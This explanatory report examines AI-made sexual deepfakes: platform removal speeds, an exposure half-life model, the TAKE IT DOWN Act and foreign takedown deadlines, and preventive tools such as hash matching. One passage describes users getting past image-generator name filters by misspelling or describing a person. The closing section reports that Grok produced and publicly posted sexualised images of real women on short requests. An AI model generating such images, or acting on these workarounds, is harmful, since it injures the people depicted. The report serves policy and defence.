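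Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of how unusual the Congress case was. If each of the 26 members had a 4% chance of getting everything removed within 48 hours, the expected number of successes would be about one, but the actual number was 14. The two studies cover different sites and count different things, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster removal was for members of Congress, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

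Qiwei and colleagues identified 13 domains that stood out for both the number of requests and the number of pages, and 12 of them were minor sites by the standards of the adult industry. They still had between 1.6 million and 55 million visits a month. Ten of the 13 offered a way to send a copyright notice. A large platform can behave differently, as X did with the copyright notices in the 2024 audit. The site hosting the fake may therefore matter more for the clerk than who is in it.

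### Search results that outlive the site

Some of the search results that the Agora researchers found for European politicians came from CFAKE, a site the authorities had already seized. In their first search, 47 records were still in Google's index more than a month after the seizure. In the September search, Shultz and colleagues still found CFAKE results for 10 members of the European Parliament, although the site had been seized in June. Sites that New York prosecutors had seized more recently also appeared in the results for 10 members.

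Their prominence did not get the results removed. One reason may be that nobody had asked, since European data-protection law lets a person request removal of only one web address at a time. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines drop every result for a domain as soon as the authorities seize it. That would help the clerk as much as a member of parliament, because neither would need to know that the result existed.

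### What platforms' own records contain

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send records of their moderation decisions to a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 records in which platforms cited illegality as the reason for acting. The estimated average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The YouTube figure mostly reflects copyright disputes, which account for 375,531 of its 408,400 records. The audit excludes X because the platform's data looked suspicious.

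Only TikTok's records gave a separate figure for non-consensual intimate images. TikTok took an average of six days to respond across 12,271 items, compared with one day for child endangerment and 54 days for fraud.

These times include the period before anyone complained. In their transparency reports for 2024, most platforms gave a median of under 24 hours from notification to action. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the item. The inference is reasonable, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and the transparency reports don't give separate times for illegal content. Platforms also attribute more than 99% of their decisions to breaches of their own terms rather than illegality, so the records in the study are a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of what they remove.

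All these figures predate May 2026, when the American removal duty took effect, and platforms may now be faster. The database also has no field for the person depicted, which is a bigger problem for anyone studying fairness. It also lacks the date of the first report, which Truong and colleagues want platforms to add. A regulator could test for favouritism by asking for that date and how each complaint arrived. It could then distinguish a complaint that a celebrity's agent sent to a contact at the company from one submitted through the public form.

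### How much of the audience a removal can save

A fast removal is valuable only if people would otherwise have seen the fabrication later. Suppose that half of all the views a post will ever get arrive within a time *h*, its half-life, and that half of the remaining views arrive in each further period of the same length. After two half-lives a quarter of the views are still to come, and after three an eighth. The share of views that a post has already had after a delay *t* is then:

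share already seen = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked about 5,000 tweets in January 2023, recording their view counts 1,000 times over 11 hours and again after 24 hours. The median tweet reached half of its 24-hour total in 79.5 minutes. The average was 131.6 minutes because a minority of tweets kept gathering views for much longer.

Other platforms are slower. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives of 20 hours for Instagram, 8.8 days for YouTube and 3.75 months for Pinterest. Its figure for Twitter, 24 minutes, is much shorter than the view counts suggest, so all of these figures are approximate. *Whose Advantage?* (2022), a study of videos on controversial topics, found that a video's daily views rarely fell to zero even towards the end of 120 days, which supports a long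 half-life for YouTube. There is no measured half-life for a page on a deepfake website that people find by searching for a name. Thirty days, between the figures for YouTube and Pinterest, is a plausible assumption.

The next table applies the formula to three total delays. Six hours might be the delay for an actor whose publicist hears of the fake at once and has a contact at the platform. The 48-hour column assumes that the victim reports the fake immediately and the host takes two days to respond. The last column adds two weeks for a clerk who does not know about the fake during that time.

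| Half-life | Seen after 6 hours | Seen after 48 hours | Seen after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (a post on X) | 96% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 1 day (close to Instagram) | 16% | 75% | Practically 100% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | 2% | 15% | 72% |
| 30 days (a searchable page) | 1% | 5% | 31% |

The actor's advantage barely helps with a post on X, because removal after six hours prevents only 4% of the views. Status matters most when content has a half-life of about a day. In that case, removal prevents 84% of the views for the actor and almost none for the clerk.

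Late removal can still help the clerk a great deal on pages that gain views slowly. If a page's views have a half-life of 30 days, removal after 16 days prevents more than two thirds of them. The other 31% happen before removal, with 28 percentage points in the two weeks before the report and only three in the two days the host takes to respond. A tool that found the page a week earlier would therefore help the clerk much more than halving the host's response time. However, the sites where late removal is most useful include the small ones that removed so little in the copyright data. De-indexing is the best substitute. If all the views came through Google, and Google took its median of 11.4 days to act on an immediate report, de-indexing would prevent about 77% of them.

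### Where the formula goes wrong

Real posts get more of their views very early and very late than the formula predicts. In a separate sample of tweets, Pfeffer and colleagues found that view counts typically rose by a factor of 3.75 between 20 minutes and 24 hours after posting, so the typical tweet had about 27% of its first-day views after 20 minutes. The formula predicts 16%. It also predicts almost no views after the first day, but the view counts of about a third of tweets grew by more than 10% over the following two days. Removal after 48 hours is therefore slightly more useful than the table suggests, especially for the few posts that keep spreading.

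People also copy and repost harmful content, which Schneider and Rizoiu model the way epidemiologists model an infection. If each harmful post leads to 0.75 more on average, and each of those leads to another 0.75, one post eventually results in a total of four, counting itself, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4. If the platform removes every post once it has produced 0.6 of its expected 0.75 reposts, the total falls to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. This prevents only a fifth of each post's own reposts but cuts the total number of posts by 37.5%. Using Twitter data on two political hashtags, they estimated that removal after 24 hours would still prevent about 29% of the harmful posts for one hashtag and 13% for the other, even though the typical half-lives were under a quarter of an hour.

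Other simulations also find that removal does more when it covers a whole topic or network. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022), deleting everything about a false election story after four hours reduced total posts by 55.6%, and deleting it after 30 minutes reduced them by 93.8%. By comparison, the formula implies that a single post on X would have had 87.5% of its views within four hours. Truong and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts and found that removing illegal posts after one day on average cut views by about 60%, while removing them after more than 46 days on average made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation.

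These results depend on the platform removing every copy. A matching bank may do that for a fake celebrity nude, but in the clerk's case, each repost stays up at least until the clerk finds and reports it.

The formula counts all views equally, but one manager who watches the bribery video matters more to the clerk than a hundred strangers who scroll past it. A fabrication can also go unseen for months until someone searches for the clerk's name before a job interview, which a half-life measured on ordinary posts would not predict.

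The formula works worst for a school group chat. Suppose that a pupil posts a fake nude of a classmate to a chat with 30 members, and that half of them see it within ten minutes. After 50 minutes 97% of them have seen it, so according to the formula, removing it then would achieve almost nothing. But the girl in the picture will share a classroom with those viewers for the rest of the school year, and any of them may have saved a copy to show to someone else. If nobody in the chat reports the picture, the company's response time makes no difference to her.

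## What takedown laws require and what they have changed

Until 2026, American platforms mostly decided for themselves how quickly to act on a report of a fake nude, unless the victim owned the copyright in the picture. The Take It Down Act set a 48-hour deadline. On paper, it treats an actor and a payroll clerk alike, since both file the same request and the same deadline applies.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images on request. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

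### From request to removal

Suppose again that someone has posted a nudified version of the clerk's staff photograph. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) allows the clerk to request removal of the picture, or to authorise someone else to do so, such as a lawyer or a helpline. A colleague who comes across the picture can't trigger the removal deadline without the clerk's authority.

The request must be in writing and must contain:

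- a signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a short statement that the clerk believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any facts that would help the platform judge this
- contact details

Unlike a copyright notice, a removal request under the Act does not require the clerk to own the photograph or make a declaration under penalty of perjury. The Act also does not require platforms to give the clerk's details to the person who posted the picture.

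The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. If a request lacks a signature or a usable location, it is not valid and the 48 hours do not begin. The Act does not require the platform to tell the person who sent the request what is missing. In its guidance to businesses, the FTC advises platforms to give every request an identifying number, tell the person when the picture is gone, and explain any refusal. Those steps would solve several of the problems that victims described to researchers, but the Act does not mention them.

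Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to identify and remove any "known identical copies". A platform could argue that the word "known" means it has no duty to search for copies nobody has pointed out, although the FTC tells platforms that they must find duplicates and that victims need not report each one. The duty also covers only identical copies, so the clerk would have to file again for every new picture that someone makes. Lawyers' summaries tend to simplify the requirement. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), for example, describes a duty to remove the image and its duplicates.

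The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for users' content or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. The FTC's examples include social media, messaging, image sharing and gaming. The law exempts internet access providers, email, and sites that mainly publish material they choose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. A search engine does not obviously fit the definition, since it is not primarily a forum for users' content. That is a serious gap for the clerk when the host ignores requests and the only option left is removing the page from search results.

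### Which images count

The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 federal law, which covers exposed genitals, the pubic area, the anus, female nipples and sexually explicit conduct. An AI-made picture of the clerk in a bikini doesn't meet that definition. The 48-hour rule therefore probably doesn't cover many of the Grok images in Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's sample, which show people in sexualised outfits.

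In the criminal part, a "digital forgery" must also look real, meaning that a reasonable person viewing the image as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic one. Defendants could argue that a large "made with AI" label takes a fake nude outside that definition. The takedown part covers intimate visual depictions in general and doesn't use the phrase "digital forgery", which gives a victim grounds to demand the removal of a labelled fake even if its maker has committed no crime.

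For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent, that the publication caused harm or was meant to, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if a child. Extortion victims therefore have a remedy before anything is published, when there is nothing for them to deny or for a platform to remove. The Act does not criminalise making a fake nude and keeping it.

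### What the Federal Trade Commission has done

The Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 25 of them, as X did in the 2024 audit, could face a penalty of up to about $1.3 million. The money would go to the Treasury. The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform, so the clerk can only complain to the FTC and hope it takes up the case.

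In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, X, Discord and Reddit, to remind them of the new duty. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore takedown requests or offer no way to submit them. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudifiers.

The FTC's (2026) warning letter, published as a template without the recipients' names, is narrower than headlines suggested. The FTC told each company that it appeared to be a covered platform and that it had failed to give people a way to request removal. The agency asked for a reply within 48 hours and added that the letter was not a formal finding. It did not object to the tools themselves. A nudifier could answer the main complaint by adding a working request form and, under this part of the Act, go on undressing photographs.

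The letters still have a legal use. To collect civil penalties under the provision they cite, the FTC has to show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct broke a rule. A company that has received a warning will find it hard to claim it didn't know.

The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December 2026, more than six months after the deadline. Its nearest case, filed in October, is against the operator of a paid service for victims of sexual extortion. The FTC (2026) alleges that the operator misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the operation. People who cannot get help from a platform or the police may turn to services like this one.

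The absence of a case is weak evidence either way, because six months is a short time for a regulator to investigate and sue, and platforms may have complied without a lawsuit. Without a case, no court has yet decided what "reasonable efforts" or "known identical copies" require.

### What prosecutors have done

Criminal enforcement has moved faster. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first seizure under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Italian police had raised the alarm, and French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of helping to run CFake. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. In the site's terms, its operators invited any upset celebrity to get in touch, then asked why she should feel disadvantaged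 when practically every other famous woman was there too.

The women on those sites were politicians, royalty, journalists, athletes and entertainers. Prosecutors had good reason to start there, since one warrant reached material about thousands of people. But this meant the first seizure helped public figures. It would be harder to build a case against a site that collects fakes of private individuals under first names or nicknames, because investigators would have to identify and find the victims.

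James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that his crimes included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum is two or three years for each offence, so most of the 15 years must come from other charges or from the number of counts. His sentence is therefore a poor guide to the penalty someone would face for posting one fake of one colleague.

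The other early cases are similar. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a July report by the newsletter Court Watch, which found three successful prosecutions, all of abusers who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do much about "more isolated and targeted" abuse by former boyfriends, classmates and colleagues. That doubt seems justified, because federal prosecutors take few cases and prefer those with many victims, whereas a private individual typically has one abuser, who may have no other targets. The criminal ban may still help in such cases if it leads a local police officer to take a complaint seriously or scares a classmate into deleting a picture.

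Supporters see the same record as a success. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation and pornography, cites the domain seizures as evidence that the Act is being enforced, which is a fair description of the criminal side.

### Removing too much

The Act's critics expect platforms to remove lawful material as well. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher who studies AI-made sexual abuse imagery, notes in Techdirt that platforms have only 48 hours to act on a request, that the law has no penalty for requests made in bad faith, and that users whose posts are removed have no right to appeal. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims over the removal, provided the facts made its publication appear unlawful, but it risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful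 one.

Rough arithmetic shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has a 10% chance of being valid and that the FTC would penalise every mistake. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of about $5,300, while removing it costs almost nothing, because hardly any post earns a platform that much, so the moderator would remove it. Now suppose a site run from abroad expects the FTC to pursue one ignored request in a thousand. Ignoring a request that is certainly valid then has an expected cost of about $53, or less if the owner thinks the FTC can't collect. High penalties with uncertain enforcement can therefore lead cautious companies to remove too much and reckless ones to remove too little.

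The first calculation overstates the pressure on large platforms, because the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply" and the FTC is unlikely to treat an honest misjudgement as such a failure. Lawyers for platforms nevertheless draw the same conclusion as the critics. WilmerHale, for example, advises clients that the immunity supports acting promptly in close cases.

Pfefferkorn thinks queer and transgender people and sex workers are most at risk of having posts wrongfully removed, because their lawful posts are more likely to look suspect. She also worries about who controls enforcement, because Trump vowed to use the Act against unflattering speech about him and the FTC's leaders have pursued an anti-pornography agenda. Many of the people who would lose posts are private individuals. An adult performer whose consensual pictures are removed after a malicious request may have no more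 access to a lawyer than the clerk does, and the Act gives her no process for getting them back.

A supporter could reply that the same features make the law usable. If the clerk had to prove the picture was fake, or wait while the person who posted it disputed this, the picture would stay up in the meantime. A request also requires a signature and contact details, which should discourage some false reports, and the law covers a far narrower subject than defamation or misinformation. Pfefferkorn grants that the takedown duty could do a lot of good. In her research, victims had a persistent fear that anyone who looked them up online would see the images, and removal might ease that fear.

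The two sides have similar views on how to improve the Act. Congress could allow appeals after removal and penalize knowingly false requests without making victims wait longer. Copyright law already has versions of both.

Only the platforms know how often either kind of error happens. Pfefferkorn asks them to publish how many requests they receive, what share they reject, how long removal takes, how many posts they restore, how many different people the requests concern, and which companies file as agents. The Act requires none of this, though she thinks it is reasonable to expect publication by the end of 2026. The last two items would matter most for judging fairness. If a few agencies filed most of the requests on behalf of a few famous clients, the 48-hour rule would mainly benefit people who already had help.

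### Deadlines in other countries

The British government announced in February 2026 that platforms would have to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It planned to do this by amending a crime and policing bill, so a British victim should check with Ofcom, the regulator, that the duty is in force before relying on it. The Online Safety Act 2023 already requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and Ofcom began enforcing this in March 2025.

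The European Union's Digital Services Act requires any service that hosts users' content to accept notices about illegal material and to decide on them in a timely, diligent and objective way, but it sets no fixed deadline. What is illegal depends on EU law and the law of each member state. The person who posted the material gets a statement of reasons and, on all but the smallest platforms, can appeal. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. The European law therefore addresses Pfefferkorn's main complaints about the American one, but its commitment to victims is vaguer.

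India has one of the shortest takedown deadlines. Since 20 February 2026, its rules for online intermediaries have given platforms two hours, down from 24, to act on a person's complaint about an intimate image of them. The same rule covers electronic impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", whether or not the material is sexual.

| Place | Time allowed after a report | Fabrications covered | Status |
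|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours | Intimate images | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 48 hours | Intimate images | Announced in February 2026 |
| European Union | No fixed limit | Anything illegal under EU or national law | In force for platforms of all sizes since 17 February 2024 |
| India | 2 hours | Intimate images and impersonation | In force since 20 February 2026 |

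A shorter limit could greatly reduce the views some posts get. By the exposure formula used earlier, if a post gets half its views in the first day and the victim reports it immediately, removal after two hours prevents about 94% of the views, compared with 25% after 48 hours. But a clerk who takes two weeks to discover the picture gains almost nothing from the shorter limit. A platform also can't do much checking in two hours, and a small one may have no moderator on duty. This raises the risk of wrongful removal, particularly under a rule that extends to impersonation, because moderators then have to tell malicious fakes from parody.

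### Fake confessions and racist recordings

The American and British deadlines apply to intimate images, so neither would help with the bribery video. Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal who lost his post over a fake racist recording, could not have used the Take It Down Act either, because it covers visual depictions and the recording was an audio clip with no sexual content. Victims of such fabrications must rely on defamation law and each platform's own policies. European law offers more protection in principle, because a defamatory video can be illegal content there, but a moderator would first have to judge whether the video was false.

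Two American bills would give victims of deepfakes more to work with.

The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue those who make or distribute sexual deepfakes of them. A 2022 federal law already allows people to sue over genuine intimate images, with fixed damages of $150,000. The bill would extend that right to forgeries and raise the sum to $250,000 where the abuse is connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had still not done so on 17 November, when Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Paris Hilton held a news conference outside the Capitol to call for its passage (Williams, 2026, *An act of DEFIANCE*). The bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before the present Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier version lapsed after the Senate passed it in 2024.

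Fixed damages especially help private individuals. An actor can point to a lost advertising contract, but the clerk would struggle to put a dollar amount on humiliation. Fixed damages might also attract a lawyer willing to work for a share of the winnings. But if the lawyer takes a third of $150,000 and sees only a 20% chance of winning and collecting, the expected fee is $10,000, which would not pay for much work on a federal lawsuit. Collecting is the main difficulty, since the defendant may be anonymous, abroad, or a student with no money. The law would most help victims who can pay a lawyer by the hour and victims whose abuser is a known adult with a salary or a house, such as the clerk if the culprit were the manager.

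The NO FAKES Act covers realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance, sexual or otherwise. The version introduced in 2025 would give everyone a right to control such copies and require platforms to take down unauthorised ones after a notice, with exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators raised free speech concerns but believed they could resolve them before a full Senate vote. The bill faces the same January deadline as the DEFIANCE Act.

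Musicians and actors have been the bill's most visible supporters, and they would gain most from the right to license and sue over copies of themselves. The notice would matter more than the lawsuit to someone in the clerk's position. Damages against an individual started at $5,000 in the version introduced, too little to interest most lawyers, but a notice is free to send. It would give the clerk a federal remedy against the bribery video for the first time, and it would have given Eiswert one against the recording.

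The free-speech problem is much greater here than with fake nudes, which hardly ever have public value. A fabricated video of a mayor taking a bribe may be a malicious lie or an obvious joke, and a mayor shown taking a bribe in a genuine video has reason to call it a digital replica. A fast takedown system with weak checks would let people use the liar's dividend to get genuine videos removed, and those with staff to file the notices would be able to do so first.

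### A forum study of the months after the vote

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, examines whether the Take It Down Act reduced the supply of fakes. The House passed the Act on 28 April 2025, which made its enactment all but certain. A week later, the site MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider cut it off. The paper treats the two events as one shock and looks for its effect on three other sites: 4chan's Adult Requests board and two large pornography forums, which it calls A and B to avoid advertising them. The data run from November 2024 to September 2025.

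The researchers used a *synthetic control* to estimate what would have happened without the vote, because forum traffic rises and falls for many reasons and a simple before-and-after comparison of posts would mislead. For each site, they made this estimate by combining data from sections devoted to ordinary pornography, which the vote should not have affected.

To illustrate, suppose a forum's deepfake section gets 1,000 posts a week before the vote, while two ordinary sections get 1,200 and 700. A weighted average of 60% of the first and 40% of the second is also 1,000. If that average follows the deepfake section closely for months, it is a reasonable guide to what the section would have done without the vote. After the vote, the ordinary sections rise to 1,300 and 750, so the average predicts 1,080. If the deepfake section actually gets 1,800, the estimated effect is 720 extra posts a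 week. In practice, software chooses weights for dozens of sections to match the deepfake section's posts before the vote as closely as possible.

To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers ran *placebo tests*. They pretended that each ordinary section had received the shock, built a synthetic control for it in the same way, and measured how much worse the prediction became after the vote. If the prediction worsens most for the deepfake section, out of 27 sections, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 3.7%.

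| Site and section | Change in weekly posts, compared with the prediction | Rank in placebo test |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, AI fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

None of the three sites showed a lasting fall in activity. The increase on 4chan was about a third of the board's average weekly volume. It has the weakest statistical support of the three clear increases, because only ten sections were compared and even ranking first among ten would happen by chance 10% of the time. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the board and found that 86.1% were requests for synthetic NCII, mostly of people who seemed to be private individuals, often described as the posters' girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.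 Site A's deepfake section allows only targets who meet a test of fame. Activity therefore grew both in places that target private individuals and in places that target celebrities.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity elsewhere rather than suppressing it. But some of the growth on other sites must have come from sources other than MrDeepFakes, even if that site was much busier at the end than on average. It recorded 48,734 posts with media over about seven years, or some 130 a week, and site A alone gained more than five times that many a week.

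Better tools are an obvious source of that growth and the main reason to doubt the paper's occasional claim that the Act or the closure caused the increases. A synthetic control made from ordinary pornography can't reproduce a surge that affects only AI-made material. If a better image generator came out in the spring of 2025, the deepfake sections would have grown faster than the others even without a vote in Congress. On site A the gap opened in mid-March, weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the law or reacting to British enforcement, and the result held when they moved the date of the shock to 16 March, but a change in tools would fit the same pattern. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so the board was recovering from an outage when the House voted.

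The study shows that activity on three large sites did not visibly shrink in the five months after the passage of a criminal law and the loss of the leading site. It can't test the 48-hour duty, because its data end more than seven months before that duty began. It also provides little evidence about the effect of punishment, because prosecutors had not yet announced a conviction. The researchers saw no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites, but the sites did not yet have a federal duty to remove anything.

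### Toolmakers, and laws across Europe

Medeiros and colleagues found a similar lack of fear among individual users in their 2025 forum data. Many knew about the regulations but weren't worried about how they would affect what they made and shared. The data also predate the platform duty and the first conviction, so these users may have been right about their risk at the time.

The study suggests why later enforcement may not change much. Laws such as the Take It Down Act grew largely out of scandals about public figures, and target the person who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it. They mostly leave alone people who supply the means, such as those who run nudifiers, share model files or write tutorials. Medeiros and colleagues call the most helpful of these people "educators" and link them to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer on the forum became a maker of fakes. In their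 view, British law does not deter the suppliers either, although it goes further by criminalising the making of such images. Even a removal duty that worked perfectly could leave the clerk exposed to the next colleague who followed a tutorial. Whether bans on the tools work better is a separate question.

European evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. Shultz searched websites that specialise in abuse for members of the EU's 27 national parliaments, and found that politicians in countries with laws against sexual deepfakes were no less exposed than those in countries without them. A law in one country has little power over a website in another, and someone in Spain can make a fake of a Danish minister. The comparison also covered only one point in time. Countries may have passed laws because their politicians had already suffered, which would hide any benefit, and some of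 the laws were too new to have had much effect. Above all, because the search covered only public figures on abuse websites, it would miss a law that led a mainstream platform to act on a private person's report or persuaded a schoolboy to delete a picture.

The 48-hour duty therefore remains untested. A direct test would compare how long reported images stayed up on the same platforms before and after 19 May 2026. Helplines that file requests for victims may already have the dates for both periods. Their records would also show whether requests from people without a lawyer or an agent now succeed as often as everyone else's, which platforms are not obliged to disclose.

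## Protections that act before an image spreads

A removal deadline like the 48-hour one in the United States starts to run only after a victim has found a fabrication and reported it. Other protections act earlier, when someone tries to make the image or upload it. How well they protect a private individual depends mainly on whether the victim, or the particular file, must be identified in advance. A generator that blocks every request to undress someone protects a payroll clerk as well as a famous actor, even if neither has heard of it, while a filter that blocks famous names protects only the actor.

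### Lists of names and faces

The company behind an image generator can check each request against a list of names and refuse any that match. OpenAI designed DALL·E 3, an image model it released in 2023, to decline requests that named a public figure. Name lists cost little to run, but users can get around them by misspelling a name or describing the person. They also cannot cover everyone, because blocking the name of a clerk called Maria Garcia would stop every other Maria Garcia from using her own name to make a picture of herself for a birthday card. A colleague who wants to make a fake nude of the clerk can also upload her staff photograph without typing her name.

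An opt-out rule lets a tool depict people until they object. In March 2025 OpenAI adopted one for public figures in ChatGPT's new image generator. Under such a rule, each person has to know that a tool exists and ask its maker to exclude them, then do the same for the next tool. An actor's agent can handle these requests. In October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video app, Sora, after a request from his estate, but few families have an estate that negotiates with software companies.

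YouTube's likeness detection searches uploaded videos for a person's face instead of their name. To enrol, the person gives YouTube an identity document and a short video of their face. Software turns the face into a numerical template and compares it with uploads. The person can review possible matches and ask YouTube to remove a video under its privacy rules. YouTube does not remove matches automatically, because they may be genuine footage or parody.

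YouTube announced in December 2024 that it would test the tool with clients of Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and athletes. In October 2025 it began opening the tool to members of its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with channels that have built an audience. Access therefore went to people with agents before people with followers. Eligibility has widened in stages, so it is worth checking whether adults without a channel can now enrol before relying on the tool to protect private individuals.

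Opening YouTube's tool to everybody would address the clerk's biggest problem, which is not knowing that a fake exists. But the clerk would have to enrol before anything had gone wrong, and few people will send a company their passport and a face scan as a precaution. The tool also searches only YouTube.

Paid monitoring firms such as Loti, which Paris Hilton uses, search many sites for a customer's face and file removal requests. People who cannot pay don't get this service, and the firms cannot search closed group chats even for paying customers.

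### Matching a known file

Two free services let a person block a particular file anonymously and without hiring anyone. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, serves adults. Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, is for sexual images of people under 18. It is separate from the American law of the same name, which came later.

Both work by hash matching. The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer, and software there calculates a fingerprint of it, called a hash. Only the hash leaves the device. The service sends the hash to participating companies, which compare it with the pictures users upload and can block or review those that match.

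PDQ, a method that Facebook published in 2019, shrinks a picture and records its pattern of light and dark as a hash of 256 binary digits. Software counts the digits that differ between two hashes and usually treats 31 or fewer as a match. If the digits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of eight. A difference of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below that average, so false matches between unrelated pictures should be very rare. A compressed or resized copy differs in only a few places and still matches, but cropping, mirroring or a wide caption can push a copy past the limit.

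A new fake is harder to match. If a nudifier repaints only the clothes and leaves the face and background alone, a second attempt on the same staff photograph might come close enough to match the first, but a fake with a new pose will not. The victim would have to have a copy of every version and submit each one.

The clerk's main obstacle is getting the file. A colleague may describe the picture but refuse to send it, or send a photograph of a phone screen that doesn't match the original. The service is most useful to victims of extortion, because the blackmailer has often sent them the image as proof. Victims can then submit its hash before anyone else has seen the picture, an option no takedown law provides. But the service works only on participating companies' sites, and the small sites that ignore removal requests have little reason to join.

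### Refusing to undress anyone

The maker of an image generator can protect people it has never heard of by blocking the undressing of anyone, instead of only particular victims. Software can check whether an uploaded photograph shows a real person, look for signs in the request of what the user wants, and examine the finished picture before showing it. This last check is especially useful because it does not depend on the user's wording, so it can catch a nude even when the request is misspelled.

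Refusing all requests for sexual images of real people also blocks adults who want to make such images of themselves, including performers who may do so for a living. A company could accept proof of consent instead, but it would need a way to tell a performer from someone who has a copy of her passport.

A stricter rule would require consent for any realistic depiction of a real person, clothed or not. When OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, it restricted uploads that showed photorealistic people, and users could put a living person into a video only if that person had recorded and shared their own likeness. Such a rule could stop both the bribery video and the fake nude. The equivalent for voices is to require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before the software clones their voice. Dazhon Darien, who faked the Pikesville recording, had only old audio of his principal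 and would probably have failed this test.

Developers can also remove sexual pictures from a model's training data so that it never learns to draw nudity well. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an early example of training data limiting what a model can do. The 2019 app DeepNude could not undress men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. But the paper also cites research in which models could still generate child abuse material after developers had filtered the training data. A likely reason is that a model can combine things it learned separately, such as what children look like and what adult nudity looks like.

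Anyone refused by one tool can look for another, so the value of a refusal depends on how many people give up. A classmate acting on a whim may well stop there, while someone obsessed with a former partner probably won't. Nobody appears to have measured what proportion give up.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures on the platform by instructing Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A short phrase such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes" was enough, according to Space Daily. Grok posted the result as a public reply, so a single request both created the fake and showed it to the woman's followers, the people most likely to know her.

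According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Musk joined in at first, reposting generated images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. The pictures soon became nastier, and Futurism reports a trend of generating images of women in swastika bikinis, including a Holocaust survivor.

Estimates of the share of Grok's images that were sexualised differ considerably. TechSpot reported that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, calculated in early January that the share was 85%. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images made over nine days, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

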